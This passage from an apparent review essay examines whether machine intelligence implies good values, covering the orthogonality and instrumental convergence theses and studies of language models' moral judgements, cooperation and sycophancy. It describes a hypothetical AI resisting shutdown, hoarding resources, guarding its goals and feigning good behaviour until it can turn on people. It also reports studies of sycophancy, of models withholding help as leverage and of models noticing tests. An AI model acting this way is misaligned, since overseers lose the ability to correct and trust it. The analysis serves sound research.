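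Bostrom rejects the second claim. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare, because human values are so complicated. Which machines get built also depends on what their designers intend. Nobody has much reason to build a machine that counts grains of sand, so such machines could be fairly easy to build and still very rare.

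Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, explain that the thesis is also compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and good values. Even if ability and kindness had a correlation of 0.5 among people, far higher than any study in the earlier sections found, some people with an IQ of 130 would still be less kind than average. Highly intelligent but unkind minds would be rarer than if the two traits were unrelated, but they would be possible.

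The same holds for machines. If developers put more effort into the values of their most capable systems, those systems may behave best. Myers and Everett think this largely explains why more capable models now tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. The correlation would then come from the developers' work and could disappear if they stopped.

It is easy to slip from the first claim to the third, as Myers and Everett do when they write that knowing how intelligent a machine is should provide no information about its goals. That would be true only if intelligence and goals were unrelated. If 90% of the most capable machines had good values and only 60% of the others did, learning that a machine was very capable would be a reason to trust it more, though not a guarantee that its values were good.

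Their own experiments suggest that the public makes the opposite mistake. In nine studies with 3,895 people in total, participants tended to infer that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. In two of the pilot studies, people rated an AI described as similar to current ones. Some then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased its intelligence, and rated it as more moral but also more dangerous. They may have reasoned, sensibly, that even a well-meaning machine can do more damage if it is more powerful. The inference from intelligence to morality is riskier, because it depends on what the developers did.

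### Able people with terrible aims

History offers plenty of evidence that high intelligence does not guarantee decency. Armstrong observes that famous scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton. Ted Kaczynski, a gifted American mathematician, killed three people with home-made bombs, and the Japanese microbiologist Shirō Ishii ran lethal experiments on prisoners during the Second World War.

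The Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg are another well-known case. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist who worked in the prison, gave them an intelligence test, and most scored above average. A test given to prisoners on trial for their lives cannot be very precise, but many of these men were clearly capable, since they had run ministries and armies.

One reliable case is enough to show that two things can go together, but not how often they do. The Nuremberg defendants were on trial because they had held high office, and people who reach high office are probably abler than average under any government, cruel or humane. To learn whether intelligence made people more or less likely to take part in Nazi crimes, a researcher would have to compare participants' scores with the scores of similar Germans who refused. Armstrong's list of scientists has the same limitation. He says it hints that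 intelligence has little influence on ethics, but anyone who picks famous examples of both good and bad behaviour will end up with a mixed list.

These cases also cover only a small part of what the thesis allows. As far as anyone knows, Ishii and the Nuremberg defendants wanted familiar things, such as promotion, power or victory for their country, and did not care whom they hurt. Their cases make it easier to believe that a highly intelligent mind could be indifferent to suffering, but they are not examples of a mind that wants only to count sand. For goals that no human has ever had, the thesis depends on the argument about prediction and planning.

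### What almost any goal requires

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful to intelligent agents with almost any final goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else, as most people want money. Money is useful for purposes as different as raising children and collecting stamps, so we can guess that a stranger wants some without knowing what she would spend it on. The thesis is a reason to doubt that a machine that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would be harmless.

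Survival is the clearest example. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day, its only goal is to make as many as possible, and it has a 1% chance each day of being switched off. It can expect to run for about 100 days and make 10,000 paperclips. If it spent its first 30 days making no paperclips and finding a way to halve the risk, it would have a 74% chance of lasting that long and could then expect to make 20,000. On average it would make about 14,800, so protecting itself is worthwhile even though it places no value on its own survival, and the same would be true if it made vaccines.

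Resources are useful for similar reasons, since more energy and more computers would help with nearly any project. Even a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might seek more resources than it seems to need. Bostrom points out that after making the paperclips, it could use extra resources to count them again and again. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but if using more resources had no downside for the machine, it would have no reason to stop.

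An agent also has a reason to protect its final goal from change. If the paperclip machine became a stamp collector, it would make fewer paperclips, so the change would be bad by its present standards. Sometimes, though, an agent has a reason to change its goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise.

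Bostrom says these tendencies have several limits. They apply to goals about the future, so an agent that wanted something only in the next second would have no reason to preserve itself. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile, especially when powerful rivals already hold most of them. Extra intelligence is not always useful either. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock.

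If intelligent agents with many different goals all seek power and security, their final goals matter more. A machine that cared about people would presumably gather resources without harming anyone and use those resources for people's benefit. One that cared only about calculating pi would have no such reason to avoid harming people, who would be in its way or made of material it could use.

Good behaviour might not reveal a machine's goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has good reasons to be polite, keep agreements and make itself useful while it depends on people. Bostrom warns that this would change as soon as it expected to get more digits by turning against them. Similarly, the abler students in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated much less when another round was less likely, though self-interest may not have been their only reason.

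### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis but think that people misuse it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they examine an argument with two premises: that machines may become far more intelligent than people and escape their control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. The conclusion is that such machines could destroy humanity.

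They object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. A machine that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that the agent takes for granted. If only instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, the conclusion doesn't follow.

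To illustrate this, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no principled reason why a machine that can look beyond the board to the power supply should not widen its view further.

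The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that the machine could consider whether some things matter more than Go, but argues that considering an idea is different from accepting it. A very intelligent machine can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence will lead it to reject the idea. To judge whether one goal is better than another, the machine needs a standard, and its only standard is its present goal. If it asks which goal would lead to more victories at Go, the answer will nearly always be the goal it already has.

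Häggström describes one kind of exception. A stronger machine whose goal is to protect ecosystems might capture a paperclip maximiser and offer it a deal. If the maximiser adopts this goal, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips, and if it refuses, its captor will destroy every paperclip it can find. The maximiser should agree to change its final goal, because doing so serves the old one by leading to more paperclips.

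The reply works if the machine has a single, clear final goal. Häggström admits that this reasoning is a little circular, because he and his opponents disagree partly about whether an intelligent mind can keep such a goal. People have many vague and conflicting goals, and can use some of them to criticise others, as when a man who values both his career and his children decides to work less. A machine with goals like these might also revise them, but it would still be judging them by concerns it already had. Müller and Cannon would therefore need to show that a machine with no concern for people could acquire one by reflection alone.

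### Whether complex goals lead to ethics

The American philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that reflection might do this. His argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from the difficulty of describing a goal precisely. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold. No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to settle many of them itself.

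This creates a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen's way out is coherence, the attempt to make all one's beliefs and goals fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. Coherence can guide a mind without being a goal in its own right. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

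1. A machine has to learn any complex final goal by seeking coherence.
2. A coherent agent makes its plans fit with those of its future self.
3. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and other agents that carry on its project.
4. There is no sharp line in the other direction either, between the machine and the people who designed it for a purpose.
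5. Those people's goals are connected in the same way to the goals of others.
6. The machine must therefore fit its own goals together with everyone's, which is what ethical reasoning consists of.

This would explain why even a machine built to make paperclips might be friendly. It would understand that its designers wanted paperclips for holding paper, and that paperclips would be useless without people.

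The last two steps are the weakest. A machine could understand perfectly why its designers wanted paperclips and treat this as a fact about them, much as people use contraception while knowing that evolution shaped their desires so that they would have children. The lack of a sharp line doesn't mean everyone must matter equally either, since people can care more about neighbours than strangers without a sharp line between the two. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee kindness, and Petersen himself cites the objection that someone could consistently want as much suffering as possible.

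Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of about 30%. That is reasonable for an argument with six steps, because if each were 82% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 30%. His later *Machines learning values* (2020) still lists how a machine could learn its final values as an unsolved problem. Petersen also allows that the argument might not apply to simple goals. A designer might specify the exact alloy and size of a paperclip, and a machine that wanted only those paperclips would have nothing to work out about its goal. If such a machine is possible, the orthogonality thesis still holds for simple goals, even if minds with complex goals tend to become ethical.

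### If there are moral facts

A follower of Kant would expect the most intelligent minds to agree on moral principles, however different their starting points. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) argues that this would apply at most to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine could be extremely good at getting results without being such an agent, and people would still have reason to worry about what it might do, even if philosophers refused to call it rational.

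Moral realists can object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and then do it. Häggström points out that this objection, like the argument from moral facts in the previous section, works only if moral facts exist, intelligent minds can learn them, and knowing them compels action. Someone who gives the first condition a 50% chance, and each later one a 50% chance if those before it are true, should give all three together only a 12.5% chance. Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a mind might be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability that takes.

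Even if all three were true, intelligent minds might not behave as we would like. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that discovered this might rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever form feels the most pleasure. Human brains are very unlikely to be that form, so the machine would be doing the right thing by killing us. Bostrom suggests that we might compromise by keeping the Milky Way and giving up the other galaxies.

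The truth could also lie between the thesis and full convergence. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that minds that revise their goals might settle on one of several stable sets of values, depending on the goals they started with. In that case, designers could not give a machine just any goal and expect it to last, but they could try to start it close to a stable set of values that people could live with.

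## Language models as a test case

Designers who hope to start a machine off with good values need to know whether making it more intelligent would help. Researchers can study this directly in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can give dozens of models the same tests of capability and values and see whether the scores correlate. They can also train two copies of one model towards different values, which nobody could do with people.

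Developers first train a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including what people consider right and wrong. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and sounds considerate.

Language models learn from human writing, so they have some human background. A correlation between their capability and their values could depend on that background, as it could among people.

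### Larger models and human judgements

The most extensive comparisons use the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million decisions about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. For example, the car might have to hit either a child or an old man. In another case, it might have to hit either a pedestrian who is crossing legally or one who is not. Researchers used these choices to calculate how much nine features, such as age, change a person's chance of being spared.

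Researchers can put thousands of such dilemmas to a language model and calculate the same nine numbers. The model's distance from people is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, so a model whose preferences exactly matched the human average would have a distance of 0.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models this way. Among open-source models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and is a rough guide to capability. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of the smaller ones were between 1.1 and 1.6.

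Newer versions were not reliably closer, though. The distance of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model doubled from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1. GPT-4 came as close as 0.6, but most of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 configurations, some of them the same model with a reasoning mode switched on or off. The correlation between a model's size and its distance from people was −0.73. A model ten times as large was on average about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were also closer. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters but only 9% at 100 billion.

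A model whose choices are closer to people's does not necessarily have better values. People in the Moral Machine tended to spare fit people over large ones (a preference of 0.2 on a scale where 1 would mean always) and people of high social status over those of low status (0.3). A model that ignored fitness and status but otherwise matched people would have a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. This is more than half the distance of the closest model in the 2024 study, yet many readers would prefer the values of the model that ignored fitness and status to the human average. German ethical guidelines for automated driving also call for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics.

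Whether the relation is positive or negative also depends on the test, as with the human questionnaires. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that a representative sample of Americans had judged. Each company's larger, more capable models were further from those judgements than its smaller ones.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

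Even perfect agreement with people would show only that a model can predict what they think, and a con artist could also give the expected answers. Predicting human answers is close to what developers first train a model to do, and the choice between two imaginary pedestrians has no real consequences.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared moral knowledge with behaviour in 26 chat models. They gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They calculated this score much as psychologists calculate general intelligence, by finding the one dimension on which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results. They then correlated the capability scores with scores on three other tests, where a higher score means better answers or behaviour.

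| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text-based adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about morality but behaved worse in both tests of behaviour. Scores on the moral knowledge test correlated more strongly with capability than the capability tests did with one another on average (0.68). Ren and colleagues therefore warn that a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

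The negative results are less certain than the positive one. With 26 models, a measured correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to −0.74. Models from the same family also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would. Scores on the adventure games differed little from model to model. Ren and colleagues draw the distinction between knowledge and behaviour only tentatively, and recommend that researchers measure how any new test relates to capability.

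A larger problem, raised in the previous section, is that developers may put more effort into the values of their most capable models. Takemoto controlled for model family and release date, but neither shows how much safety training a model received. He also chose mostly models that had received it, because models that have only been pretrained often give unusable answers to such questions. Myers and Everett argue that a capable model without safety training, or one retrained to remove its effects, does not show the same agreement with human morality.

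Base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, offer a partial check. Ren and colleagues report that their results generally changed little when they used 27 base models instead. Moral knowledge therefore probably improves with capability even without safety training. But sycophancy also increased with capability, and the relation was almost the same in the base models (−0.66). One possible reason is that a more capable model is better at working out from a question which answer the user would like.

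### Reasoning and cooperation

Economic games test behaviour more directly than moral questions do, although the points awarded are worth nothing to a model. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models from four companies, with and without explicit reasoning, over 100 runs of each game.

In the dictator game, the model could give away any part of 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In the public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each contribution left the contributor with 50 fewer points and gave each of the other three players 50 more.

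| Models (without and with reasoning) | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 50% and 42% | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% and 30% | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 49% and 28% | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41% and 32% | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

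The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison, but the gap varied widely. Claude cooperated nearly all the time with or without extended thinking, so reasoning does not always make a model defect. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. In these two games, which company built a model mattered at least as much as whether the model reasoned.

Some of these pairs may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore also varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned in the public goods game. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered immediately. With five or six steps of reasoning, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

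This is better evidence that reasoning caused the change, but the content of the steps may matter more than their number. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A list that ended with a reminder to consider the other players might have had the opposite effect. The researchers could test this by changing only the last step and keeping the number fixed.

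Li and Shirado compare the results to a theory that people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection. The human evidence for this theory is weak, because preventing people from deliberating made almost no difference to how much they gave in the pooled experiments.

The reasoning models also did badly as a group. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall. Among students, by contrast, the abler groups learned to cooperate in repeated games. However, the students knew that each game was likely to continue, whereas the models knew only that future interactions were uncertain.

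### When players can punish and reward

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models more opportunity to sustain cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which allowed members to reward or punish one another. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. Each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

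| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
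| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The models without explicit reasoning contributed more, and Llama matched the 18.3 tokens that people had averaged in an earlier experiment. o1-mini's explanations described contributing nothing as the best way to maximise its own payoff. Yet it earned slightly less than players would have earned if none of them had ever contributed or punished anyone. It is hard to describe a strategy as the product of superior reasoning when it leaves everyone worse off, including the player who chose it.

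The three o3-mini results complicate the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation, because this model contributed more the more it reasoned. However, it earned least at the highest reasoning setting. Punishment helps explain the low earnings, since each token a player spent on it took three from the target. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at the highest setting each come from a single run, so they are weak evidence for or against the claim.

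DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-round public goods games, but always contributed more than five tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game. How often a model cooperates in one game is therefore a poor measure of its general values, as it is for a person.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also finds no single pattern. It concludes from 38 games that models have become alike in competitive play, while their cooperation still varies between companies and generations. A model's skill at pursuing its own advantage may therefore be a poor predictor of how willing it is to help.

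*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which an agent lost nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, and its recorded reasoning contained 373 terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". GPT-4.1-mini almost never reasoned about withholding help, but it still did badly because it lacked the competence for the task. Counting successful collaborations would not show whether a model was unwilling to help or unable to, much as confused players can distort the results of human games.

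*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that models' written reasoning sometimes failed to mention a fact that had clearly influenced the choice, and it recommends inferring a model's preferences from its choices as well as its reasoning. It also found that models quite often mentioned that they might be in a test, particularly when the full reasoning was available. A model that recognises a famous economic game may give the textbook answer but act differently when it manages a real budget.

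This also affects how to interpret the low cooperation of reasoning models. In the experiments, the models were told how to earn points but not whether to maximise their own points or the group's. A model that has learned to solve problems with a single correct answer may treat the game as another of these, with the highest score as the aim. In that case, reasoning made it more consistent in pursuing the goal it had assumed, not greedier. A fairer test of its values would state that real people would receive the money.

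### Changing a model's values

Comparing existing models cannot fully separate capability from values, because the models differ in both. Retraining copies of one model is a better method. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be prosocial or antisocial in a trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner who may send some back.

The prosocial models expected to get more money back from partners they knew nothing about. They also sent more to unfamiliar people. The differences depended on how the partner had behaved before:

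| Partner's record over ten exchanges | Prosocial models sent | Antisocial models sent |
|---|---|---|
| Returned money | About $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Exploited the sender | $4.30 | Almost nothing |

The models trained to be antisocial could still tell a reliable partner from an exploitative one, a skill that a selfish player needs, and they were generous when this was likely to benefit them. Someone who saw only their dealings with reliable partners might have thought them nearly as kind as the prosocial models. However, a trust game tests only a small part of capability, and some of the antisocial results varied considerably between training runs.

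Developers can also change a model's values by accident. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model's behaviour worse across a wide range of questions. For example, a model trained to give bad advice on one subject might begin to give harmful answers on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that some questions draw much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the damage seems to depend on what the model had already learned.

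If good values followed from capability alone, a small amount of narrow training should not be able to undo them while leaving the capability intact. The orthogonality thesis allows for this. To show that it has happened, researchers need to give a model the same tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge before and after retraining. If these scores fell as sharply as its moral scores, the training might simply have damaged the model. If only the moral scores fell, the experiment would be much stronger evidence that values can change independently of capability than any correlation between different models.

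### What people infer from intelligence

Pilot studies by Myers and Everett suggested that the public tends to assume capability and values go together. Their five main studies, all preregistered, compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. Some participants read that the agent's intelligence was high or low. Others read that it rose from very low to superhuman because of a machine learning breakthrough, for OmegaAI, or a pill, for Tom.

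The table gives some effects as *d*, the average change in standard deviations. It gives others as the share of the variation in ratings that the description of intelligence explained, after allowing for other factors in the design.

| Study | People | Design | Effect of higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Different people read about high or low intelligence or morality | 11% of the variation in perceived morality |
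| 1b | 739 | The same people rated the agent before and after a breakthrough | Morality rose by about 1.1 points out of 7 for the AI and 0.2 for the man |
| 2a | 353 | As in 1a, but only for intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals | 50% of the variation in moral competence and 16% in moral motivation |
| 2b | 362 | As in 1b, with the definition from 2a | Moral motivation rose by *d* = 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the man |
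| 3 | 365 | People said how much the breakthrough would change each trait | For the AI, *d* = 1.25 for moral competence and 0.92 for moral motivation |

Moral competence here means knowing moral norms, predicting harm and explaining why an act is wrong. Moral motivation means wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to be more morally competent, and the ETHICS results support this. But participants also expected it to be more morally motivated, even when the researchers had defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had.

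The effects are large partly because the descriptions were extreme. A jump from very low to superhuman intelligence is far greater than the difference between one year's chatbot and the next, and people may have thought the original AI was too simple to care about anything. All participants in the main studies were from the United Kingdom. Some may have guessed the hypothesis, especially in Study 3, where the researchers asked directly what a rise in intelligence would change.

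Participants did not always expect a more intelligent AI to be safer. In Study 3, they expected the breakthrough to make the AI more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) but also more dangerous (0.46). In Study 2b, however, they saw the AI as very slightly less dangerous after its intelligence rose (−0.17).

People expected similar changes in Tom. In Study 3 they thought the pill would increase his moral motivation almost as much as the breakthrough would increase the AI's (*d* = 0.89), although in the large personality studies more able people described themselves as no kinder than others. When Myers and Everett considered expected motivation and competence together, people who expected a larger rise in motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness, while those who expected a larger rise in competence expected a slightly smaller one. People's trust in a more intelligent agent therefore seems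 to depend mainly on the belief that it would care more about acting morally. The studies of models support this belief much less than the belief that it would know more.
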